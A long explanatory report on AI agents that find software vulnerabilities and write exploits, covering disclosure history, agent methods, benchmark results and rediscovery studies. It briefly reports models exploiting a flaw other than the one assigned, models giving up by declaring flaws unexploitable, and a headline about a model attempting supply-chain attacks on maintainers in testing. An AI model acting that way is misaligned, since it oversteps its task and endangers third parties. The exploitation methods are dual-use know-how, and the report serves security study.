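# Should AI agents hunt for software vulnerabilities and write exploits, and does the work's value to people count against it?

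## What are vulnerability hunting and exploit writing, and what can be handed to an AI agent?

Vulnerability hunting is the search for mistakes that let someone make software do things its owner has not allowed. Exploit writing is the building of code or other input that uses such a mistake to do something forbidden, such as running commands on another person's machine. People do both for a living, for sport and for crime. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public catalogue of known flaws, whose entries carry the label CVE, grew by 48,244 entries in 2025. For decades, skilled people did this work by hand with some help from machines. AI agents, which are language models that run tools, read the results and work through many steps towards a goal, can now do much of it. Whether they should is mostly a question about safety, because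 the same skill both protects and endangers everyone who depends on the software. The question also concerns the people who do this work, many of whom love it.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws, defines a vulnerability as any condition or behaviour that lets someone break a security policy, written or unwritten. A vulnerability can be a programming error, a careless setting or a bad interaction between two sound programs.

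### One flaw from start to finish

Smallpix is an invented program that shrinks photographs for websites. Each photograph's file can include a caption and a number giving the caption's length. Smallpix sets aside room for 200 characters, then copies in as many as that number specifies. Its author forgot to include a check that the caption fits.

A hunter chooses Smallpix because thousands of sites run it, it accepts files from strangers, and nobody seems to have looked at it closely for years. Choosing a target well is a large part of the skill. *Vulnerability Research in the Age of AI* (2026), published by Snyk, a company that sells security tools, describes it as the stage where people keep their biggest advantage over machines. The choice also determines how much the result matters, since a flaw in a shared component also affects software that relies on it. Bajaj and colleagues report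 that Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a tool that other programs use to keep logs, affected about 17,000 software packages.

To find the flaw, the hunter follows the strangers' data through the code until something looks wrong. In this case, the caption's length comes from the file, and the line that copies the caption doesn't check it. This is only a suspicion so far, because another part of Smallpix might reject long captions before they reach that line, in which case there is no vulnerability.

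To settle the matter, she makes a photograph with a 5,000-character caption and opens it on her own copy of Smallpix, which crashes. That file is a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a vulnerability is real. It saves the next person a lot of work. If a claimed flaw does not exist, the demonstration fails to trigger anything. For this reason, *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, an essay from the university JKU in Linz, calls for AI agents to deliver working demonstrations along with their claims.

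An exploit is more serious than a crash. The extra characters in the caption overwrite neighbouring memory, some of which controls what the program does next. If the hunter can work out which characters land where, she can write a caption that gives her control of the web server. Modern operating systems shuffle the layout of memory and halt programs that show signs of damage, so turning a crash into control may take a second flaw or weeks of work. CERT/CC uses "exploit" even for a program that only shows that the flaw exists. In this report, "proof of concept" means that demonstration, and "exploit" means a program that gives its user power over the target.

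Next she writes to the maintainer, the person responsible for Smallpix. The flaw is a zero-day until the maintainer knows of it and has fixed it. The maintainer, who may well be an unpaid volunteer, must then triage the report, which means checking that it is true, judging how serious the flaw is, and ranking it against everything else in the queue. The fix may be a single line, but making sure that it removes the cause and breaks nothing else takes longer. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw fully.

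A fix protects nobody until someone installs it. The maintainer fixes Smallpix once, but every website that runs it has to update its own copy. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. In companies, a software update can take more than six months to reach 90% of employees' machines, according to work that Lbath and colleagues cite. CERT/CC notes in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) that fixing some connected household devices can require replacing them, which may never happen.

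### Who hunts, and why

Software companies employ teams to search their own products for vulnerabilities, and some search other people's products too. Google's Project Zero, for example, reports flaws to makers across the industry. Freelancers earn part of their living from bug bounties, the rewards that makers pay to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Apple offers up to $2 million for a remote attack that needs no action by the device's owner, and buyers on grey and black markets also bid for such attacks. Academics hunt for flaws too. The Arizona State University group that published *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* found, exploited and repaired a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, and won $10,000 from a Google programme for it. Competitors play capture the flag, a contest in which they break into purpose-built targets to retrieve hidden strings.

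States collect vulnerabilities too, for spying and sabotage as well as for defence. After the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, CyberScoop reported an ongoing debate in policy circles over what a government should do with the zero-days it learns of. Criminals use vulnerabilities to make money. In 2023, a ransomware attack through a zero-day in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, exposed personal and medical data from some 2,000 organisations.

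Pay is only part of why researchers do this work. I Am The Cavalry, a volunteer group that works on security and public safety, lists five kinds of motive: protection, puzzles, prestige, profit, and protest or patriotism. It says most researchers have at least two. The puzzle motive matters for any argument about automation, because a machine that solves the puzzle deprives these researchers of the chance to solve it themselves.

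Vulnerability research is dual use, meaning that the same work can serve defenders or attackers. In the Smallpix example, a thief would pick the same program as the hunter for the same reasons, suspect the same line and build the same crashing photograph. Their actions first differ when she reports the flaw to the maintainer and he sends his caption to somebody else's server. Lbath and colleagues divide vulnerability research into four tasks (finding flaws, validating them, repairing them and checking the repairs) and judge only repair to be primarily defensive. Defenders use exploits too. Penetration testers break into systems to learn whether a weakness is real, and the owner's consent distinguishes them from attackers.

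### Whom to tell, and when

The idea that a well-meaning person may attack software to improve it dates back to at least 1993, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published a paper on improving the security of a site by breaking into it. *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, by flyingpenguin, recalls that the paper was controversial. Teaching people to attack software raised the same doubts. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026), writers on the subject answered that defenders cannot become competent without learning attack, so schools should teach it under codes of conduct and supervision. Practitioners now widely accept that searching for vulnerabilities is legitimate, but the dispute over publishing them lasted longer.

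Software makers used to ignore private reports, and some threatened the people who sent them. Full disclosure, the practice of publishing every detail at once, grew out of that frustration. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Bruce Schneier argued that attackers find secret flaws without help, and that only bad publicity makes companies spend money on fixing flaws, because the harm falls on customers. A columnist in Computerwoche made the opposing argument that only the discoverer can attack before publication but anyone can afterwards, while fewer than half of administrators install a fix within a month and some never do. Publication can force a maker to act and still hurt users who are slow to update, so the two arguments are compatible, which is partly why the dispute lasted.

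The compromise was to tell the maker first and publish later. A hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote an informal standard for this in 2000, according to CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?*. Weld Pond of the hacker group L0pht told ZDNet that most researchers already worked this way, since large makers had begun to deliver fixes within weeks. People first called it "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC and others came to prefer "coordinated disclosure" because finders and makers each used "responsible" to mean whatever suited them. The finder usually stays silent for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, and then publishes whether or not a fix exists. Schneier accepted this arrangement only if the threat to publish stayed real, but in *Recent Developments in Full Disclosure*, Schneier (2011) called it "an uneasy truce" and thought it was breaking down, as makers of phones and embedded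 devices faced the issue for the first time.

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days does little harm only if nobody else finds it in the meantime. Such rediscovery used to look rare. Lbath and colleagues cite one estimate of 5.7% a year for zero-days in private hands. In November 2026 two large finders decided that they could no longer count on this. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company, which makes the Claude models, writes that it sees more rediscovery as models improve, though it gives no figure. Project Zero is moving more slowly. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, sets 90 days for now, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028, after vendors warned that a sudden change would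 expose unrepaired flaws to attackers. Some open-source maintainers had already given up on secrecy. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Ruano Rincón, 2026) quotes a message in which Willy Tarreau says he predicted the end of embargoes months earlier and now simply releases the fix, leaving needless detail out of the notes.

### What a machine can take over

People have long used automated tools to find flaws. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Run on Smallpix, it might well find the long caption. Static analysis examines code without running it, for instance by tracing where data from strangers can flow. It would probably flag the copying line, along with a number of harmless ones. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a contest for systems that found flaws, demonstrated them and patched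 them automatically.

These tools need a person to specify what counts as wrong. Suppose Smallpix also let any logged-in user open anyone's private albums. Nothing would crash, so a fuzzer would find no fault. Finding the flaw requires knowing that the albums are meant to be private. An agent can often infer that from the code and its comments, guess where the rule fails, and test the guess. Bajaj and colleagues describe a case from the core of Apple's operating systems, where a comment said to reuse a memory area if it was large enough and the code beneath it tested for the opposite. Anyone who understood the comment could spot the error, but a fuzzer would have needed an elaborate set-up to trigger it. Agents also build such set-ups. The Snyk researcher asked a model for the code that connects a fuzzer to a program, and came back from making coffee to find working software that would have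 taken him a day or two to write.

An agent is more flexible than a fuzzer but somewhat less predictable. Happe and colleagues point out that a fuzzer searches at random but only produces a list of crashes, whereas an agent chooses its own actions, which nobody can list in advance. Much therefore depends on the harness (the software that gives the model tools, tasks, limits and checks) and on how much of the job the person keeps.

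An assistant answers questions and leaves every action to the person. The Smallpix hunter might ask it whether any other line checks the caption's length, then look for herself.

A supervised agent reads the code, runs the tests and revises its guesses, while a person sets the target, approves certain steps or helps when it gets stuck. In the Arizona State group's work on its Linux flaw, the agent found the cause of the crash in several hours without help, then spent two days failing to get past one obstacle in the exploit until a human expert supplied the missing idea. In another project, the agent asked its supervisors to buy a piece of Bluetooth equipment.

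An agent that runs alone receives a target or chooses one, and the person sees the results. Checking those results does not count as supervision on the scale that Lbath and colleagues use, because the agent has already done the whole task. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) still classed full autonomy as an aspiration, but Lbath and colleagues report that by October 2025 agents had found, validated and patched flaws in real software on their own.

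Even when an agent could do everything, people still have to decide how much to delegate. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, since the same model can work under a user who operates it, approves its steps or only watches. The right amount of delegation can also differ between stages. The Snyk researcher loves writing proofs of concept but thinks it is ceasing to be a good use of his time, because a model can do it with a few minutes of his attention. He finds it is often faster, though, to write a report himself than to check a machine's draft properly. Happe and colleagues observe that supervision guards against accidents but not against malice, since a criminal can approve every step of an attack.

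### Who is choosing

At least four parties can face the question of whether AI agents should do this work, and their choices differ in reach. A practitioner decides how to spend her own hours and which stages to hand to an agent. A software maker decides whether to run agents on its own code and whether to accept reports that agents wrote. Maintainers of critical open-source projects, for example, can apply to Anthropic for free periodic scans. An AI company decides which models to release, to whom, and with what safeguards, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. A government decides what the law permits, through export controls and other rules, and what its own agencies do with the flaws they find.

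A reason that justifies one of these choices may not justify another. If the hunter reads code by hand because she prefers it, she may find fewer vulnerabilities in a year, but other hunters can still use agents on the same programs. If the maintainer of Smallpix turns agents away for the same reason, every website that runs Smallpix bears the risk of missed vulnerabilities. An AI company can withhold its own model, but anyone can download other developers' open-weight models and run them without supervision. A government can ban a practice for the firms and researchers within its reach, but they include most of the people who would have reported what they found.

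## How do AI agents find flaws and write exploits, and how good are they?

The strongest agents of autumn 2026 can break into a well-defended network without human help. In November the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many of the defensive practices experts recommend. The model got in on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, got in on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had no planted way in. In April the institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a much easier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

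The break-ins were cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. When existing tools fell short, the models built or repaired their own, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. But real attackers would have a harder time. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests.

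Also in November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security work, to a small group of approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives the company's figures. The model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same harness. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity.

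OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level that none of its models had reached before this year's Astra family. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, important systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

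### Search, then verify

Thomas Ptacek spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living. His *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, uses a model to find vulnerabilities. Carlini downloads a program's source code and runs the same agent once for each file. Each run gets the same short instruction to look for a vulnerability, starting from its own file, and writes a report on what it finds. Carlini then gives each report to a fresh run, which has to confirm that an attacker could exploit the flaw, and he drops the reports that fail.

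In Smallpix, the invented photo-shrinking program, one run would start at the file that reads captions, another at the file that saves the finished picture, and so on through the program. Many runs would find nothing or report a flaw that doesn't exist. A run that started near the captions might report the missing length check, and a separate run would then look for any other line that stops long captions before they do harm.

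The repetition helps because a language model's output is partly random, so each run can turn out differently. Starting each run from a different file also sends it along a different path through the code, so together the runs cover a lot of code. Ptacek thinks anyone could write the scripts in 15 minutes. Carlini's team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities, and Ptacek puts the procedure's success rate at almost 100%. The procedure also finds flaws other than memory errors like the one in Smallpix. In Ghost, a popular program for publishing websites, it found a flaw that lets attackers send their own commands to the site's database.

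Agents can check a suspected flaw by running the program and learning from what happens, which is the main difference from how people used these models a year earlier. According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026), in 2025 people mostly asked a chatbot to read a file and write up any bugs. The resulting reports flooded bug bounty programmes, and most described flaws that nobody could reproduce. The essay describes a chain of four agents. The first reads the code and lists suspect lines, the second looks for an input that reaches each one, the third alters that input until the program crashes, and the fourth tries to turn the crash into an exploit. Static analysers and fuzzers had long covered parts of this chain, but each part still took a lot of expert labour.

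Failures from before this change no longer show what agents can do. *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026), security writer Jericho's blog reply to Ptacek, describes a trial with ChatGPT a couple of years earlier. Jericho gave it a code repository and asked for one of the simplest kinds of web flaw. Every flaw it reported was false, and some were in files that did not exist. Jericho suspected that results like Carlini's take long, specialised preparation, but the procedure Ptacek describes needs very little. Models also improved quickly between the trial and the reply. OpenAI reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag problems rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025.

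### When more computing buys more exploits

Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, predicts that the number of hackers a state or gang employs will soon matter less than the number of tokens it can process. (A token is a fragment of text, the unit in which AI companies measure and bill a model's work.) The prediction applies only to tasks that meet two conditions. The agent must have the tools and environment it needs to search for solutions without human help, and there must be a fast, accurate way to check each attempt automatically.

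Exploit writing meets both conditions unusually well. An agent with its own copy of Smallpix can crash it thousands of times without disrupting anyone. The result is also easy to check, because the forbidden action either happens or it doesn't. In one of Heelan's tests, the target program had no ability to open a network connection, so the harness waited for a connection, which would show that the exploit had worked.

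Heelan's experiment, published in January 2026, used QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. One of his agents had already found a zero-day in it, so no exploit existed for a model to copy. He built exploit-writing agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and gave them six scenarios with different defences and goals. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most solutions took under an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

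In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file to disk from a version of QuickJS with all its file-handling functions removed and several modern protections turned on. It succeeded in just over three hours for about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so he estimates the true cost was closer to $150.

He cautions that QuickJS has at most a tenth of the code and complexity of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so success there only suggests what might happen with a browser. He also notes that the agents used known gaps in the protections and broke none of them in a fundamentally new way. Human exploit writers usually work the same way, so this second caveat reflects how exploits are normally written more than any weakness of the models.

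Live intrusion, or work inside someone else's running network, fits Heelan's conditions less well. An agent can't rehearse the whole attack on a private copy first, because it has to discover some of the network as it goes. A wrong move may alert the defenders, who throw the intruder out and end the search for good. Heelan compared this to running a company's servers, where an agent that deletes the main database can't try again. He thought he could infer little about such tasks from his results, but he doubted that they would remain beyond agents' abilities.

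Zero Energy partly addresses that doubt. The Astra models found their way through an unfamiliar network, which is a search in a live environment. But no defenders were watching, so the models faced no penalty for a wrong move, and that penalty was Heelan's main reason for caution.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed public comparison of how well models write exploits. Its 898 tasks are built from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn this proof of concept into an exploit, as the Smallpix hunter does after the crash.

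To succeed, the agent must run code with powers it should not have, and prove it by retrieving a secret string it could not reach without them. A second agent reads the record of the run and judges whether the exploit used the given flaw or an easier one. Wang and colleagues tested two of these judges on 58 runs that experts had labelled. One agreed with the experts on all 58 runs and the other on 56.

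Each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the usual defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Solved, of 898 | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
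| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models differ widely in how well they write exploits. Mythos Preview solved ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company. Carlini used Opus 4.6 to find 500 vulnerabilities, so a model can be very good at finding flaws and still poor at exploiting them. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they concluded that the flaw could not be exploited. GLM-5.1 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose later GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on cyber tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 about where the best closed models were half a year earlier.

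Defences stopped about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's, and left the four weakest models with no working exploits. These defences include memory shuffling and a barrier in V8 that keeps damage in one area from spreading to the rest of the program.

In some ways the test understates the models' ability. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string in 226 tasks, but 69 of those did not count because it had used a different flaw from the assigned one. Sometimes an agent abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and looked for another. More time also helped Mythos Preview. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, it was still solving new tasks well past two hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving after 30 minutes. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. On the other hand, the tasks leave out Windows,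 iOS and Android, and the agents were given an input that triggers the flaw, which a hunter would first have to find.

Six months later, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Mythos Preview had solved 157 tasks, or 17.5%. OpenAI may have allowed more time or used a different harness, so the size of the gap between its models and Mythos Preview is uncertain. The gap is in the same direction as the jump on Linux flaws, where OpenAI kept the harness the same.

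### How large a step was Mythos Preview?

According to Anthropic, the oldest flaw that Mythos Preview found was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped two layers of containment. It also wrote an exploit for FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave complete control of a file server to anyone who could reach it over a network. People without expertise could also use the model to find and exploit sophisticated vulnerabilities.

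When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it could not find an exploit benchmark hard enough to measure the model. It relied on searches for new zero-days until two academic tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, appeared. An older benchmark, CyberGym, tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it, according to Tech Jack Solutions, while Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 51%.

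ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests exploits against V8. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* explains that it awards credit in five steps, up to running any command on the machine. Mythos Preview scored far higher than GPT-5.5, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that never got into Zero Energy, nearly matched it. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes scores of 74.2% for Mythos Preview, 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 78% for Claude Mythos 5.

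In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence for the research group Epoch AI and assessed exploit writing and flaw finding separately. Ho found a real leap in exploit writing, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Anthropic and its partners reported many more vulnerabilities after the model arrived, but they had also begun to spend much more on looking for them. If Heelan is right that using more tokens produces more results, an older model with the same budget would also have found more.

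### Will agents replace human researchers?

In March 2026, Ptacek predicted that within months a large share of important vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, would consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking it to find zero-days. He called this outcome "locked in".

Ptacek argues that the work is hard for people because researchers spend only about a fifth of their time on computer science and the rest on enormous jigsaw puzzles. In the 2000s, for example, elite exploit writers knew a surprising amount about how computers draw fonts, because font code handles data from strangers and was useful for building reliable exploits. He thinks a model starts with most of the pieces because it has absorbed vast amounts of source code and every published class of bug. It can also test its own results and doesn't get bored.

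Few experts would spend weeks learning how a printer or a hospital's database works when a browser exploit brought more money and prestige. Many unglamorous programs therefore went unexamined, which gave them some protection from attack. Agents let both attackers and owners examine these programs with much less expert effort.

None of the veteran researchers Ptacek consulted disputed the direction, but some doubted how far it would go. One, whom he calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, agreed that agents would produce working zero-days in practically everything, but regarded these as variations on documented themes and pointed out that many techniques have never been written down. Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for the very best researchers. He answers that most exploit writing is not new science, and that the most consequential flaws of his own career tended to be boring.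 Jericho agrees that most real break-ins need nothing exotic.

There is little evidence on undocumented techniques. Heelan could not find GPT-5.2's solution to his hardest scenario described anywhere online, though he suspected that professionals already knew it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, gives a better indication. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest models have improved quickly, but neither of these two solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", where Ptacek's friend expects people to keep an advantage.

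Layered defences looked like a stronger obstacle in March than they do now. A friend of Ptacek's at a large software company expected them to keep exploits difficult to write even after flaws became easy to find, and the ExploitGym results of May partly supported his prediction. Then OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra attack a browser and a hardened operating system. Experts supervised the tests but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model found several zero-days in the browser and combined them into a working exploit in 29 hours. The testers then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, and the model adapted its exploit to the public release in another 12 hours. It also took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

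Layered defences still slow attackers down and stop weaker models, but they no longer reliably stop the best ones. Jericho adds that they never did much to protect a website with a flaw that gives direct access to its database.

The same friend expected that people who master advanced analysis tools would do best in the future. Agents are learning to use those tools too. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, describes a project in which GPT-5.5-Cyber examined zlib, a heavily reviewed program for compressing data. The model predicted that rereading the code was unlikely to help, so it built a set of fuzzers in a day, which can take a specialist weeks. When one of them produced a crash, the model determined that the crash was unlikely to occur in practice.

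Missed flaws are a more persistent problem. PentesterLab also reports that Eddie Zhang tested several AI tools on a vulnerability in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. Nobody had published the flaw, so no model could have memorised it. An autonomous agent searched for almost 12 hours, used 60 million tokens and missed it. Leading models found it on only some attempts. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, because its simple harness made it read every file in turn. Almost every model recognised the flaw once it read the right file.

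This supports Carlini's method, since the agents' problem was how much of the code they read, not how well they understood it. It also means that an agent finding no flaws is weak evidence that the code is safe, unless somebody knows which files the agent read.

Agents do worse when they can't see the code. Joseph Thacker and a colleague spent five months building a bot to hunt for flaws in websites. They reported 126 of the flaws it found, 88 of them serious, but about 80% of its raw findings were false. A second agent that tried to disprove findings brought that down to around 60%, still far from Carlini's near-perfect rate. At one point the bot used 80% of its tokens trying to log in. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gives agents 100 private web targets without source code or hints. Claude Opus 5, the leader in late November, solved 22. No Astra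 model appears in the top five, so stronger models may do better, but these results are far below those on open source code.

Direct contests between people and machines are rare. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, August 2026) describes one that Hack The Box, a security training company, held in November 2025. Teams with and without AI attempted the same 36 challenges. Teams with AI solved them at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of teams. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times as fast as the best human teams, but the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human. The best AI team solved 32.

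The result fits the view that AI helps average teams most and that the best people can still go further. But it predates Mythos Preview and both Astra models, so it can't show where the limit is now. Repeating the test would also be difficult because few top teams now compete without agents. At the company's 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams brought their own.

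## When does finding a flaw make people safer?

Publishing a fix for a flaw tells attackers about it, and many users install fixes late. A report is therefore likely to make people safer mainly when attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. Researchers were already debating this twenty years before agents began finding hundreds of flaws.

### The case against looking

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) compares two ways a flaw can come to light. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it and the maker publishes a fix. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into machines whose owners are slow to update. In the second, an attacker finds it and uses it in secret until somebody notices, and then the same public attacks follow. The second is clearly worse. But if the researcher keeps quiet, attackers may never find the flaw, and then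 it does no harm.

Reporting causes the public harm for certain. Silence causes both the secret and the public harm, but only if an attacker finds the flaw independently. If p is the chance of that, reporting reduces the expected harm only when

p × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

p has to exceed 0.5 if secret attacks do as much harm as public ones, and 0.8 if they do a quarter as much. Rescorla thought secret attacks usually did less harm, because few attackers know of the flaw and heavy use reveals it.

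He then tried to estimate p. If people find flaws in random order and a program has thousands of them, an attacker will rarely find the one a researcher found last month. Fixing that one also leaves the attacker plenty of others. If the supply were small, people should find fewer flaws in a program as it ages. Rescorla looked for such a decline in a public database and found no clear one in any of the four operating systems he examined. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the data, which exaggerated any decline, people still took about two and a half years to find half the flaws.

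Rescorla argued that even if attackers eventually find every flaw, most people would rather suffer a harm later than now. Economists express this preference by discounting future harm by a percentage each year. At 3% a year, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would do at least 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher. At 12% a year, the threshold rises to about 50%.

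He thought the evidence for hunting was weak, though he did not claim to have proved that hunting is useless. He thought some of the effort should go into faster updates and better recovery from attacks. He exempted research into new kinds of flaw and into automatic ways of finding flaws. That exemption covers inventing hunting agents better than using them every day, because most of what they find is new examples of known kinds of flaw, which he doubted were worth publishing.

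Simon (2004), replying in a mailing-list thread named after the paper, wrote that in his experience different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla answered that nobody had studied the question enough. Arnold Reinhold warned that the most dangerous attackers, such as hostile governments, were probably saving up flaws for later, which would make the harm from undisclosed flaws larger than Rescorla assumed. Ariel Waissbein said that the real benefit comes from studying many flaws to learn how to prevent a whole class of them.

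### How often do two people find the same flaw?

A year later, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* quantified Simon's objection. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit several people with finding the same flaw. Ozment checked which of them had worked independently, partly by writing to them. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders before the fix came out, usually within a few months of each other.

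Ozment also explained that flaws aren't discovered in random order because people use similar tools, search the same exposed parts of a program, and rush to any newly fashionable kind of mistake or target. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries, the sort of code that Smallpix would rely on. Hunters can therefore keep finding the same few flaws even in a program that contains a huge number of them.

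Two larger studies appeared in 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, from the research organisation RAND, is the source of the 5.7% a year that Lbath and colleagues cite. Ablon and Andy Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group whose collection they treated as a stand-in for a government's. They split the period into one-year intervals and calculated the share of the group's secret flaws that had become public by the end of each, removing those flaws before moving to the next. The median share was 5.7%. With 90-day intervals it was 0.87%, and over the full 14 years 40% of the flaws became public. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

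Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports instead. They collected 2,679 mostly serious flaws from the records of four open-source projects and found that at least two separate parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%, before the fix became public.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
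| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The study's first version gave higher rediscovery rates, which Schneier (2017) announced in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* as 15% to 20%, but some of the Chrome duplicates turned out to come from a single person or Google's own testing system finding the same flaw twice. The OpenSSL figure is probably too low, because the project's records credit only one of the two teams that found Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in that library, within days of each other in 2014.

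The two studies' results differ mainly because they covered different flaws and different finders. RAND studied flaws that professionals had chosen to exploit, most of them in closed-source products such as Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues counted whatever people reported in open-source software, where many hunters look at the same code for the same bounties. People also rediscover easier flaws more often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that the rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws in its programmes and 28.1% for those one severity level down.

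Neither study measured Rescorla's p, the chance that an *attacker* finds the flaw, because attackers don't report what they find. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that RAND counted flaws that became public, while the fear is that a rival spy agency will find a flaw and keep it secret. The real risk is lower than RAND's figure if such agencies search different software from one another, but it may be much higher if they search the same software.

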